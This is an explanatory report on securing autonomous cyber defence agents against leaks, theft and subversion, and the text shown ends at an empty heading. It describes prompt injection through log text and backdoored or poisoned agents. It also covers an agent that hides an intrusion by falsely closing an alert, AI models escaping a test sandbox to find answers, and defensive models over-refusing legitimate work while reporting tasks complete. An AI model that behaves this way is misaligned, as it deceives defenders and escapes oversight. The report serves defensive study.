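# Securing autonomous cyber defence systems against leaks, theft and compromise

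## What an autonomous cyber defence system consists of and what attackers want from it

An autonomous cyber defence system is software that watches a computer network, judges when someone is attacking it and acts to stop the attack with little or no human approval. The action can be minor, such as closing one connection, or disruptive, such as cutting a server off from the rest of a company's network. Organisations automated much of the watching long ago, but they have mostly left decisions about how to respond to the security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that triage alerts and respond to incidents. The people in a SOC work at human speed. Microsoft (2026) described a phishing campaign (one that tricks users into giving up access to their accounts) that took about fourteen days in late 2025. More recently, comparable activity took 85 minutes and spread from 10 targeted users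 to 3,000.

Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 experts for *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint study by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute in London and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and found that people used the term "autonomous cyber defence" for very different things. Their working definition, given in full in CSET's American edition, *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, covers systems that harden machines, manage networks, detect threats, and respond to and recover from intrusions "without direct human tasking". Such a system plans and carries out its own course of action, but only inside the organisation's own network and within bounds that people have authorised. The definition therefore excludes striking back at an attacker's computers.

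These systems differ from older security tools in their emphasis on action. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, an overview of an agent design from a NATO research project, Kott (2023) called the agent "a doer, not merely a watcher". The design has five functions: sensing the state of the system, planning and choosing an action, negotiating with other agents, executing the action, and learning from the result.

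Lohn and colleagues drew up six requirements for putting autonomous cyber defence systems into service. An agent has to adapt to new threats, keep records that people can audit, let operators redirect or stop it, show them enough to follow events, and work in networks that differ from the one it trained in. The sixth requirement is that the system and its agents be secured against being "leaked, stolen, or compromised". Lohn and colleagues discussed this only briefly, warning that adversaries could steal an agent and take it apart, and that skilled attackers could manipulate its inputs to make it take whichever wrong decision they wanted. This was advice about a future technology, as in 2023 they found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use.

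### Two kinds of agent

The 2023 study predicted that defensive agents would come from reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that scores how well it did, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Formally, a policy π with weights θ assigns a probability π(a | o; θ) to each action a after an observation o, and training searches for the θ that maximises the expected sum of rewards. The weights are the learned numbers inside a neural network, and anyone who copies them can run the agent.

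Defending agents train in "gyms", which are small artificial networks where they face scripted or learning attackers. The second CAGE challenge, a public competition built on an Australian gym, had thirteen computers, 62 observations and 158 possible defensive actions, such as cleaning an infected machine or setting up a decoy. The winning entry used only 36 of those actions. Its largest neural network had 62 inputs, 64 hidden units and 36 outputs, for a total of 6,372 weights, and all its networks together had 20,938. At four bytes per weight, the whole agent would fit in about 84 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo.

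An agent can also earn its reward in a way that makes the network useless. Lohn and colleagues describe an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every machine, and which achieves it by turning every machine off. Gyms also differ from working networks. Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap (2025), in *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence*, distinguish simulated networks, where code represents each machine as one of a few possible states, from emulated networks, which consist of virtual machines. They still count realistic training environments among the field's open problems.

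Other network defence agents are built on large language models. A large language model is trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a text, and on its own it can only produce more text. A surrounding program, often called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness gives the model instructions and data, checks the output for a request to use a tool, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) credits work on retrieval and tool use from 2020 onward with turning static models into systems that act over many steps. Unlike a policy with 62 fixed inputs, a language-model agent can interpret a log format or a piece of code that it did not see in training.

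The same flexibility creates a weakness, because instructions and evidence reach the model in one stream of text. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to a failure to separate commands from data. Attackers write part of what ends up in the logs, so a defensive agent routinely reads hostile text, while most office assistants encounter it only occasionally.

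### What defensive agents may do in late 2026

Language-model defenders are now on sale. Microsoft introduced Perception in July 2026 and made it generally available on 17 November. It coordinates "red" agents that look for ways into a network, "blue" agents that triage alerts and investigate attacks, and "green" agents that deal with the weaknesses found. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that four blue agents and a reconnaissance agent left preview that week. Microsoft says its Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, its security suite, but this figure doesn't measure how often the agent's verdicts are right. A second agent reconstructs the attack and recommends a response, such as isolating a device, and people approve critical actions.

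Whether the green agents make changes themselves is less clear. On its product page for Perception, Microsoft writes in one place that they remediate and harden, and in another that they recommend actions. The difference matters greatly for security because an attacker who hijacks an agent that only recommends actions must still get a person to approve them.

In Microsoft's security range, the agents that read the widest range of data mainly propose actions, while some narrower functions act without human approval. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced "vulnerability shielding", a preview feature, on by default, that temporarily protects machines with unpatched flaws and applies controls autonomously during an active attack. Microsoft's Defender documentation also describes automatic steps that contain network addresses, suspend user accounts and isolate a device once analysis indicates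 with high confidence that an attacker is working from it. The isolation expires after a set time, and operators can lift it after investigating.

Smaller vendors have gone further in developing the agents themselves. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent, on general sale since July, that Blackpoint designed to contain high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. Google has had a comparable set of red, blue and green agents since May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. Governments want wider use of such agents, but with some caution. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.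 The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, keep permissions to a minimum and require human approval for high-impact actions.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning are found mainly in state-funded research. QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* describes a British defence programme that builds and tests them for military platforms, and the American research agency DARPA has a similar programme called CASTLE. The products in use therefore only partly meet the 2023 definition. Most of the experts Lohn and colleagues consulted had expected this and regarded partial autonomy as a necessary intermediate step.

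### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment that starts a script on her laptop. The attacker now has remote code execution, the ability to run chosen programs on someone else's machine. The laptop has endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which runs with high privileges on each computer, records activity, and can block programs or isolate the machine. The EDR sensor records that a document launched a script and that the script contacted an unfamiliar server. These records are part of the telemetry, the logs, alerts and measurements that a defensive agent uses to assess what is happening. A telemetry feed sends them to a central store, where a detection rule raises an alert.

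The harness now assembles the model's input. It starts with the standing instructions, which state the agent's job, the machines it must leave alone and the programs the company regards as harmless. It then adds the alert and the agent's memory, which contains notes from earlier cases, perhaps including one that the finance department runs a similar script every month. The model processes this input with its weights, which may sit on the company's hardware or in a provider's data centre, and produces a request to list everything the script started. The harness carries out the request with one of its tools, the programs that let the agent search logs, fetch files or change machines.

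One tool might run the suspicious script to see what it does. The script should run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from everything else, but sandboxes can fail. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate described an OpenAI test in which AI models left their intended test environment, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in third-party software. The models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the solution to the test. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual deployment safeguards off for the exercise.

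Every tool call needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to another system that the caller has permission. Microsoft defines the identity of a Security Copilot agent as the credential it uses to authenticate and reach the data it needs. The customer's administrator sets that identity and what it can access.

After a few rounds, the model proposes isolating the laptop. Software outside the model checks the proposal against the agent's authority, which is the set of actions the software allows the agent to take. The software then runs the action, refuses it or asks an analyst. If the proposal passes, a tool call goes to the EDR system, and the sensor blocks most of the laptop's traffic but keeps its connection to the security services open. New telemetry then reports the change to the agent.

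A reinforcement-learning agent goes through the same steps with fewer parts. Its telemetry is a row of numbers, its policy picks one action from a fixed list, and it has no written instructions. Both kinds of agent also depend on two components that operate before an alert arrives: the training environment, which shaped the weights, and the update channel, which delivers new weights, instructions, tools and detection rules.

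### Leak, theft and subversion

Attackers can harm the owner through any of these components, but not always in the same way. A leak exposes information, such as the list of programs the agent ignores. Theft gives the attacker a working copy of the agent, or the access it holds. Subversion makes the agent serve the attacker while it still appears to work for its owner. Leaks and thefts usually involve exfiltration, moving data, weights or secrets out of a system without permission. Subversion doesn't have to move anything out, so an owner who watches only for outgoing data can miss it.

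| Component | What an attacker could learn or take | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or policy | A copy to run and to rehearse attacks against | A backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger |
| Instructions | Exemptions and limits | A new exemption |
| Memory | Past incidents and known weak points | False notes that steer later cases |
| Tools | The range of systems within the agent's reach | Results sent back to the model |
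| Credentials | Access to every system that accepts them | Wider permissions for the agent |
| Telemetry feed | A picture of machines, users and gaps in monitoring | Missing or invented evidence |
| Update channel | Detection rules before their release | Code on every machine that accepts the update |
| Training environment | The network layout and attacks used in practice | Rewards or data that teach the agent to overlook something |

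One kind of harm often makes another easier. A thief who has copied a policy can test attacks on the copy until it fails to respond to one, then use that attack on the original. Kott also expected malware to search for the agent and destroy it. This is a cruder aim, and the owner can at least notice that the agent is missing.

### Who attacks, and for what

We have partly inferred what each kind of attacker wants from a defensive agent by looking at how they treat other targets. Criminals mostly want money, and to get it they need the defence not to respond for a few hours. Stolen credentials or a reliable way to get an alert closed would be enough. Stealing a model is probably worth the trouble only if they can practise on it or sell what they learn. There is a market for such knowledge. The phishing campaign that took fourteen days ran on EvilTokens, a kit that its makers offer as a service,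 and a trick that works against one widely used agent could be sold the same way.

States have more patience and a wider range of aims. Some want to keep access for years without being noticed, so knowing what a defender can and cannot detect is valuable to them in itself. Others want to destroy systems at a chosen moment. Just before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia released malware that wiped computers. Engineers analysed it within hours, but Lohn and colleagues report that it was still disabling Ukrainian machines at least a month later. A state with a copy of the defending agent could test such malware against it beforehand. States also try to use commercial agents for their own purposes. Just Security cites Anthropic's assessment of November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had jailbroken Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, meaning that the group had got it past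 its safety restrictions.

Insiders already have access that outside attackers would have to steal. An engineer at the vendor may be able to copy the model's weights, and an administrator at the customer can widen an agent's permissions or add an exemption. They may act for money, out of grievance or under pressure from one of the other groups.

Suppliers provide the models, tools, data feeds and updates. A supplier is often only the route for someone else's attack. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker compromises a product or component so that its users install the attacker's code themselves. But a supplier can also have interests of its own, such as keeping customers' telemetry to train its next model. The number of suppliers is growing, since three of Perception's agents can now reason over signals from other vendors' products. Customers have limited means of checking any of these suppliers.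 Lohn and colleagues reported a concern that companies keep the workings of their defence products opaque to protect intellectual property.

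## Why a compromised defender does unusual damage

Attackers already misuse the high-privilege programs that companies run, such as backup software and remote-support tools. A compromised defensive agent could do more damage because it combines four properties. It has permission to isolate machines, delete files and change detection rules. People and other systems trust its traffic and reports. It can hide an intrusion by not reporting it. And many organisations run the same design, so a method that defeats it in one may work in all of them.

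An autonomous defender needs the power to disrupt the system it protects. Kott likened the agent in the NATO design to a robot that "must be given a chain saw", since fighting malware involves deleting or quarantining software, and no design can guarantee that the agent will never delete the wrong thing. *Autonomous Cyberdefense Introduces Risk* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) treats autonomous defence as essential against fast, large attacks, but warns that an agent's actions may harm a system's functions, its security or people's safety. In one of its examples, an agent fighting an attack on an oil refinery disables critical controls and causes an explosion that kills nearby residents. The paper mainly addresses unintended harm, but an attacker who has subverted the agent can choose what harm it does and when.

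Researchers disagree about how much human supervision would help. Kott argued that a person who steps in during a fast attack will probably make things worse, and that people should instead shape the agent through its goals, constraints and training data. That advice is reasonable for an agent that works as intended, but if the agent has been subverted, it leaves nobody able to stop the first harmful action. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes authorising autonomous defence only when its actions are bounded, interruptible and recoverable, and can be reconstructed from evidence afterwards. Isolating a laptop can meet that standard fairly easily, but deleting the only copy of a file can't, because the file can't be recovered.

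### What EvilEDR tested

Conventional EDR products have all four properties and a longer public record than AI agents, so they provide most of the evidence. *EvilEDR* (Alachkar, Gaastra et al., 2025) examines what happens when an attacker installs a second EDR product on a computer that the company's own EDR already protects. The second product is genuine and signed by its vendor, but the attacker controls it. The technique exploits no flaw in the software.

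The researchers used products from Microsoft, Elastic, Sophos and Trend Micro, and tested all 12 pairings in which the attacker used one product and the company used another. They followed a 2023 exercise in which MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, imitated the espionage group Turla. The exercise has ten stages, from the first foothold to the theft of emails. When the attacker used Turla's usual tools, the four products had detected the attack in 38 of 40 cases, counting each product at each stage as one case.

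The repurposed EDR worked much better for the attacker. In four of the ten stages, including installation, gaining the highest privileges and surviving a restart, none of the 12 pairings led to an alert. The company's product often recorded the activity but didn't classify it as malicious. When the attacker stole data, only three pairings led to an alert. In all three, the attacker was using Sophos, which had no built-in function for retrieving files.

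Other steps were much less successful. Actively searching the computer for files and network locations set off alerts in all 12 pairings, and most attempts to move to other machines did too. Across all stages and pairings, the company's product raised an alert in 51 of 120 cases. The signature and the vendor's reputation protected the tool itself, but not everything the attacker did with it. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because MITRE ran its exercise in 2023 and vendors may have improved their products since.

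When the attacker used a cloud-hosted product, the agent's traffic also looked like ordinary security traffic, because the agent communicated with the vendor's own internet addresses. The researchers also used the attacker's product to isolate a computer from everything except the attacker's server. The company's console showed the computer as offline and received no more logs from it. An analyst could easily assume that someone had closed a laptop, although the person using it would probably notice the lost connection. The product's tamper protection made it hard to remove even after discovery, and a company might have to reinstall the operating system.

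The attacker needs local administrator rights to install the product, which is a demanding requirement. Companies can block the attack by restricting who may install software and what software may run. They can also use simple rules to look for the drivers and processes of EDR products they haven't approved. Alachkar and colleagues told the four vendors about their findings in December 2024. Two had replied by late January, and one of them rated the issue as low severity.

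EvilEDR shows what a defender can do for an attacker, but it gives less evidence of how easily an attacker can take over the defender a company already has. The researchers had first tried such a takeover and found a flaw that defeated one product's tamper protection, but integrity controls kept them from fully compromising the products.

### Attacks on the owner's own defender

Earlier researchers had turned installed security products against their owners. In *Aikido* (2022), Yair, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, tested 11 products and found he could make six of them delete the wrong files. Security products can delete malicious files that an ordinary user has no permission to touch. Yair gave the products a file they should delete, then redirected the deletion to a different target before it happened. Without administrator rights, he could destroy an administrator's data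 or leave a computer unable to start.

The six products came from four companies. Some used a Windows function to delay deletion and others used their own code, but Yair could misdirect both. In Microsoft's products he could delete only whole folders, which would barely hinder someone trying to wipe a computer. He suspected that more products had the weakness, because he had only failed to find a way to delay deletion in the other five. Microsoft, Trend Micro and the maker of Avast and AVG released fixes, while SentinelOne's was still pending when he presented the work. Such fixes don't always last. *EDR = Erase Data Remotely* (Bar and Cohen, 2024) describes a flaw found in 2023, a way around its fix, and then a way around the next fix.

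Shmuel Cohen, one of the two, also analysed Cortex XDR, an EDR product from Palo Alto Networks. According to SecurityWeek's *Research Shows How Attackers Can Abuse EDR Security Products*, he found that it kept detection rules and exemptions in files he could read, and he used the exemptions to get ransomware past it. He then fully subverted the product by running his own code inside one of its processes, undetected and with some of the highest privileges on the machine. He could also stop the owner from uninstalling the product.

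Palo Alto Networks, the vendor, disputed how serious this was. In *Proof of Concept (PoC) Bypasses Protection Modules in Cortex XDR Agent* (2024), it said that practical attacks required administrator privileges, that it had released an update blocking the technique, and that it knew of no malicious use. According to *Evil XDR* (2024), a news report from the time of Cohen's presentation, one weakness was still open.

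An attacker with administrator rights can already do a lot of harm, but vendors design EDR to keep monitoring after an attacker gains those rights. Alachkar and colleagues describe this as a main purpose of tamper protection. The need for administrator rights therefore makes the attack less likely but does not much reduce its consequences.

More recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond a few old bugs. In 2026, Check Point Research's *BTR Reforged* described how a Microsoft-signed component that Defender uses to clean up infections could make arbitrary changes to files and settings, again without exploiting a software flaw. Akamai has also compromised a trusted security component and used its privileges to disable other defences.

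Real intruders have the easier option of logging in. Apostol (2024) reported in *Cybercriminal Gang UNC3944 Runs VMs Inside Victims' Infrastructure via vSphere and Azure* that the incident-response firm Mandiant had seen a criminal group use exposed login details to reach victims' applications, including CrowdStrike's security software. An attacker with sufficient permissions in the console of such software can give the defender orders without breaking into the agent.

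### How a defender hides an intrusion

Most attackers who target a defender try to switch it off. Sophos' *Shared secret* calls this a critical step in today's multi-stage attacks and reports that the tools for it have become more sophisticated since 2022. Ransomware groups write some of these tools and buy others on underground markets. However, a sensor that stops reporting gives its owner a reason to investigate.

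A subverted agent can avoid this by continuing to report everything else. An agent that triages alerts may need to give only one wrong verdict. It marks the attacker's script as harmless, closes the case and handles thousands of other alerts correctly, so its overall accuracy hardly changes. If the SOC reviews only the cases that the agent escalates, nobody looks at this one.

Language models can also refuse legitimate defensive work by mistake. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models with safety training refused 43.8% of defenders' legitimate requests to help harden a system and 34.3% of those to analyse malware. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent may fail while "reporting the task complete". The study tested people working with models, so its claims about agents are projections. Its results also suggest that telling a model it has authorisation may make refusals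 more common, which complicates writing an agent's standing instructions. An attacker who learned which material triggers refusals might be able to stop an investigation without controlling the agent.

Attackers can also make a defender too active. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* warned that attackers might cause machine-learning systems to label legitimate files as malware in order to damage defenders' trust in them. If the agent is authorised to delete those files, the false alarms also do direct damage. After a few such incidents, the SOC may start ignoring the agent or turn it off, which gives the attacker the same result as disabling it.

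### When the agent is worth the risk

Kott responded to these dangers by weighing the harm an agent might do against the losses if it doesn't act. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, makes that comparison explicit.

Let p0 be the probability that an organisation suffers a serious breach in a year without the agent, and p1 the probability of an ordinary breach with it. Let q be the probability that someone subverts the agent, and suppose that this does k times the damage of an ordinary breach. If an ordinary breach costs L, the expected loss is p0L without the agent and p1L + qkL with it. Deploying the agent reduces the expected loss only if p0L is larger than p1L + qkL. Dividing by L and rearranging gives:

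p0 − p1 > qk

Suppose the agent cuts the yearly probability of a breach from 0.10 to 0.04, and a subverted agent does three times the damage of an ordinary breach (k = 3). The benefit is 0.06, so q, the yearly probability that attackers subvert the agent, must stay below 0.06 / 3 = 0.02. If attackers subvert it more than once in fifty years of use on average, the agent does more harm than good, even though it more than halves the number of breaches.

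The limit depends heavily on k. If a subverted agent can wipe every server and the damage is ten times normal, q must stay below 0.006. If the organisation instead lets the agent only recommend actions, the agent might reduce breaches only to 0.07, but a subverted copy might do no more damage than an ordinary breach. The organisation could then tolerate any q below 0.03. An agent that only recommends actions is therefore the safer choice if the organisation has little idea how likely subversion is.

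The model leaves out the price of the agent and assumes that each dollar lost does the same harm, however large the total loss. A company that a single large loss would bankrupt should insist on a lower q than the formula allows. The model also treats q as fixed, although attackers will probably put more effort into subverting an agent as more organisations come to depend on it.

### One design in many networks

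Concern about uniform software predates AI agents. In 2003, Geer and colleagues argued in *Cyberinsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* that dependence on one dominant operating system was a security risk because one flaw could affect almost everyone. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) cites their paper in its discussion of AI and cyber conflict.

A second illustration compares 1,000 organisations that have independent defenders with the same 1,000 using copies of one defender. In both cases, each organisation has a probability q = 0.001 that an attacker subverts its defender this year. An attack on one independent defender does not affect the others, but whatever subverts one copy of the shared defender subverts them all.

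| | Independent defenders | One shared defender |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number compromised | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | About 1 | About 32 |
| Chance that none is compromised | About 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are compromised | Practically zero | 0.1% |

The expected number compromised is nq = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 in both cases. With independent defenders, the standard deviation is √(nq(1 − q)), or about 1. With a shared defender, the number compromised is either 0 or 1,000, and the standard deviation is n√(q(1 − q)), or about 32. The shared defender looks better in most years because nothing happens. In a bad year, however, all 1,000 are compromised, whereas the chance of even ten compromises among independent defenders is about one in ten million.

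Real products fall in between, since customers configure them differently and install updates at different times. If ρ is the correlation between compromises at any two organisations, the variance is nq(1 − q)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 10, so modest overlap between defenders, such as the same underlying model in two vendors' products, could matter a lot.

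The total damage may also grow faster than the number of victims. If a thousand organisations need help in the same week, they compete for the same incident-response firms, so each one waits longer and loses more. In terms of the first illustration, a shared failure raises k. An error in a security product can spread widely even without an attacker, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows machines in July 2024. Attackers also target such products, as the compromise of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, showed.

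AI adds ways for defenders to share a weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers organisations that use generative models to write software, defend it and test it. Poisoning data used to train all three models could lead to insecure code, a defender that classifies the attack as normal and a tester that doesn't check for the problem. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that AI components are often vulnerable and could concentrate too much information or control.

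Sharing a design also has advantages. A large vendor can afford better security than a thousand separate teams, and it can repair every copy quickly, as Palo Alto Networks and the maker of Avast did with automatic updates. If the shared defender in the illustration were half as likely to fail, the expected number of compromised organisations would drop to 0.5, but the standard deviation would still be about 22. An individual customer might sensibly accept that trade-off, but a government or insurer that must deal with all the victims at once might not.

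### Is this just ordinary privileged software?

A sceptical security engineer could accept all of this and still argue that a defensive agent needs only the controls that companies should already apply to other privileged software, such as limited permissions, signed updates, protected logins and lists of approved programs. Backup systems and remote-management tools also have high privileges, trusted traffic and thousands of customers.

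The conventional cases mostly support the sceptic. Restrictions on installing software stop EvilEDR, and integrity controls defeated its researchers' original plan. Aikido relied on flaws that vendors could repair. Cohen's attack on Cortex XDR required administrator rights. Stolen console logins are a common problem with known remedies.

A company's defender may notice when someone subverts a backup system. If someone subverts the defender itself, it may not report the attack, so the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on it. Separate monitoring is an ordinary control, but companies buy autonomous defenders partly because they don't have enough people to check everything twice.

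The gap is larger when the defender is a model that text can mislead. Ordinary integrity controls check whether anyone has altered a program and whether the right account is running it. A prompt injection changes neither the model's weights and signature nor the agent's credentials, but a single sentence in a log can cause the model to classify an intrusion as a scheduled test. If the agent reads emails or web requests from outside, the attacker may not need administrator rights or even an account on the network. Palo Alto Networks' reply about Cortex XDR would offer little reassurance against this kind of attack.

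Aikido is the closest precedent, because Yair also supplied only the input and relied on the defender's privileges to carry out the attack. But his attack depended on a specific error in how products handled deletion, which programmers could correct. A language model has no comparable line of code that controls which sentences it treats as true, and an attacker who fails with one wording can try another. A wording that works may also work on other customers' copies of the same model. The model may then write a fluent explanation of why it closed the alert, and an analyst who trusts its reports could well accept it.

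CSET has advised organisations to assume that machine learning "will never be foolproof" and to offset its weaknesses with tools that don't use it. This restores much of the sceptic's case, because ordinary controls still limit what a manipulated model can do. If an agent's credentials don't allow it to wipe a server, malicious text can't make it do so. In the break-even formula, these controls can keep k small even where nobody knows how to bring q close to zero.

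## Where the agent runs and how it survives on a compromised machine

Limited permissions contain a manipulated agent only if the attacker can't rewrite the software that enforces them. How hard that software is to rewrite depends largely on where it and the agent run. Lohn and colleagues described the basic trade-off in 2023. An agent that runs on the computers or routers it defends will probably be easy for adversaries to steal and reverse engineer. An agent that makes its decisions in a separate data centre is easier to guard, but attackers get more chances to interfere with the messages between it and the machines it protects.

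An agent's size limits where it can run. An agent on a defended machine has to leave enough memory and processing power for the machine's normal work. The 84-kilobyte winner of the second CAGE challenge would fit almost anywhere, and Lohn and colleagues found that it took about a millisecond to choose an action. They expected even modestly larger agents to need separate computers with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks. A language model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. Many office laptops have no more memory than that.

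The language-model defenders now on sale therefore run mostly in a vendor's cloud, while a sensor on each computer collects telemetry and carries out commands. A split design adds a small agent on the computer to make urgent decisions.

| Design | What an attacker with administrator rights on one machine may gain | What happens on that machine when the link is cut |
|---|---|---|
| On the device | The whole agent, including its weights, instructions, memory and credentials | The agent keeps working, without updates or outside help |
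| Remote | Use of the sensor's credential, control over the machine's telemetry and a view of the orders sent to it | Only rules already stored in the sensor still apply |
| Split | The small local agent, its rules for asking for help, and control over what the remote agent sees | The local agent continues with less ability |

The remote design looks best in the middle column, but the data centre is a far more valuable target than any one laptop. An attacker who broke into it could give orders to every customer's machines and perhaps copy the weights too. For an office network with a reliable connection, one well-guarded agent is probably still safer than thousands of copies on laptops that people can lose. A vehicle or ship that loses contact for hours needs an agent on board.

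### When the link is lost

An attacker with administrator rights can cut the link to a remote monitoring centre with a single firewall rule. Kott expected sophisticated malware to disrupt or spoof communications with the centre as one of its first actions. Spoofing is worse, because the centre keeps receiving reports that the machine is healthy. Encryption and authentication stop an outsider from forging those reports, and a counter in each message stops anyone from replaying old ones. But an attacker who controls the machine may be able to sign false reports with the sensor's key. Keeping the key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that uses keys without revealing them, prevents the attacker from copying the key but not from using it on that machine.

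The centre can notice an agent's silence more easily than a false report, provided that it expects regular messages. Suppose 10,000 computers each send one message a minute and 1% of messages get lost at random. If the centre raises an alarm after two missing messages in a row, it will get about 1,440 false alarms a day (10,000 × 1,440 minutes × 0.01²). Waiting for three cuts this to about 14 a day. Waiting for four cuts it to about one a week, but gives the attacker four minutes before anyone looks. Real networks would produce more false alarms than this, because people close laptops and whole offices go offline together.

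The owner also has to decide what the local software may do on its own. Giving it more authority when the link fails lets an attacker put the weaker agent in charge of stronger actions by cutting the link, while giving it less lets the attacker disable it the same way. A reasonable compromise is to let it take steps that people can undo, such as isolating the machine, but not to let it delete anything until contact returns. Kott recommended a clear protocol for handing control from the remote centre to the local agent and back, partly so that the two don't work against each other when both are active.

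### AICA, a design that assumes malware is already present

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed on-device design. It is the full version of the NATO design that Kott later summarised. It covers a single military platform, such as a vehicle or drone, where malware has infected, or is suspected of infecting, one or more computers. The enemy may be jamming the radio, or the crew may be keeping radio silence to avoid detection. Nobody on board has the time or skill to fight the malware, so the agent has to do it alone.

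One scenario in the design begins with a parked vehicle and infected maintenance equipment. The malware enters the vehicle's steering system and probes the onboard network for the battle management system, which handles orders and reports. The agent in the steering system detects the probing and warns the other agents on board. When the malware breaks into the battle management system, the agent there notices a configuration change outside scheduled maintenance. By the time the malware tries to take over the radio, the radio's agent has set the radio to refuse such changes. The agents then isolate their systems and start recovery. The scenario is hypothetical, and nobody tested it against a real attacker, but it shows why several agents can be better than one, since the warning helped protect the radio after the malware had already compromised two other systems.

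Because malware will look for the agent and try to destroy it, Kott and colleagues require the agent to stay hidden, resist compromise and work with little or no outside contact. It must also send its controller, on request, data for judging whether it is still trustworthy. Stealth conflicts with communication, since every warning to another agent creates traffic that malware might notice, so the design sometimes has the agent stop collaborating and work alone. Stealth also loses much of its value once an enemy captures a vehicle, because the enemy can study how its agent hides and build malware that finds the others.

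Organising the agents involves a similar trade-off. A master agent that commands simple client agents is easier to coordinate, but an attacker who disables the master disables the whole defence. Agents that organise themselves can keep protecting part of the platform after losing contact with the rest, but their communication is more complicated and they have to decide which other agents to believe. Kott and colleagues warned that an enemy could introduce fake agents to influence joint decisions, or use one compromised agent to teach the others something that makes them more vulnerable.

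### Self-propagation and the captured agent

Under the design, an agent can also copy itself to another friendly computer, but only "under exceptional and well-specified conditions of military necessity". This could restore protection on a machine whose own agent has been destroyed. Security researchers have long objected to "good viruses", self-spreading programs meant to do something useful. Kott and colleagues replied that their agent isn't a virus, since it spreads only under explicit conditions and only to authorised, cooperating machines.

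That reply holds for an agent that still follows its rules. A captured agent gives the enemy a working method of installing software on friendly computers, possibly along with credentials those computers accept. If the agent's own code checks whether conditions are exceptional, the enemy can remove the check. Self-propagation also weakens the rule that the agent may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides, because a subverted agent could install itself on any computer it reaches and then act destructively there.

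The receiving computer should therefore make the decision. It could require a permit that names the destination and an expiry date, signed by a commander with a key that no agent holds. But an agent is most likely to need to spread when it can't reach a commander. Issuing permits before a mission would help, though an enemy who captures the vehicle would also get any unexpired permits.

Shared keys create a related risk, which we can calculate. For simple devices, Kott and colleagues suggest giving each one m keys drawn at random from a pool of S, so that two devices can communicate if they happen to hold a key in common. The probability of that is:

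p = 1 − C(S − m, m) / C(S, m)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, with a pool of 10,000 keys and 100 per device, p is about 64%. Capturing one device reveals 1% of the pool, so the enemy has a 1% chance of holding the key that protects a given link between two other devices. After 50 captures, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Each extra copy of the agent that carries its own keys gives the enemy another place to steal keys.

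Kott mentions self-destruction as a last resort when an agent can't otherwise operate safely. Self-destruction might also keep the agent's secrets from an enemy who captures it, but not if the enemy cuts the power and copies the storage first. An attacker who learns what triggers self-destruction can also set it off to remove the agent.

### Tamper protection and secure boot

Ordinary computers have some of the self-protection that AICA requires. The Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, can mark a security product's process as protected. It then blocks ordinary programs from stopping that process or changing its memory, even if an administrator runs them. Vendors also protect the product's files, settings and uninstaller from tampering.

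These measures make attacks harder, but they depend on the kernel. Attackers often get into the kernel by installing a legitimate signed driver with a known flaw, and can then remove the protection. Flaws in the security product can also let attackers get around these measures, as Cohen showed by running his own code inside a Cortex XDR process.

Secure boot protects the kernel while the computer starts. Code built into the hardware checks the signature on the first piece of software, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. If an attacker has replaced any of this software, the check fails and the machine should refuse to continue. Every later check depends on the first ones, but Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, report that most motherboard makers leave AMD's hardware version of this check, Platform Secure Boot, unconfigured. They also found a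 way to bypass it on AMD's Milan generation of server processors, through a flaw in code that AMD can't change after manufacture.

A signature doesn't prove that software is current, because an old version with a known flaw is still correctly signed. Some computers prevent a return to old versions with a counter that can only go up. *Hello Again* (2026) describes a small circuit board that defeats this protection when attached to a laptop's firmware chip. Attackers with physical access can use it to guess the PIN for Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system. On AMD laptops the attack works even if the chip itself has no flaw. A stolen laptop can therefore be a greater threat to an on-device agent than malware.

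### Encrypted memory and remote attestation

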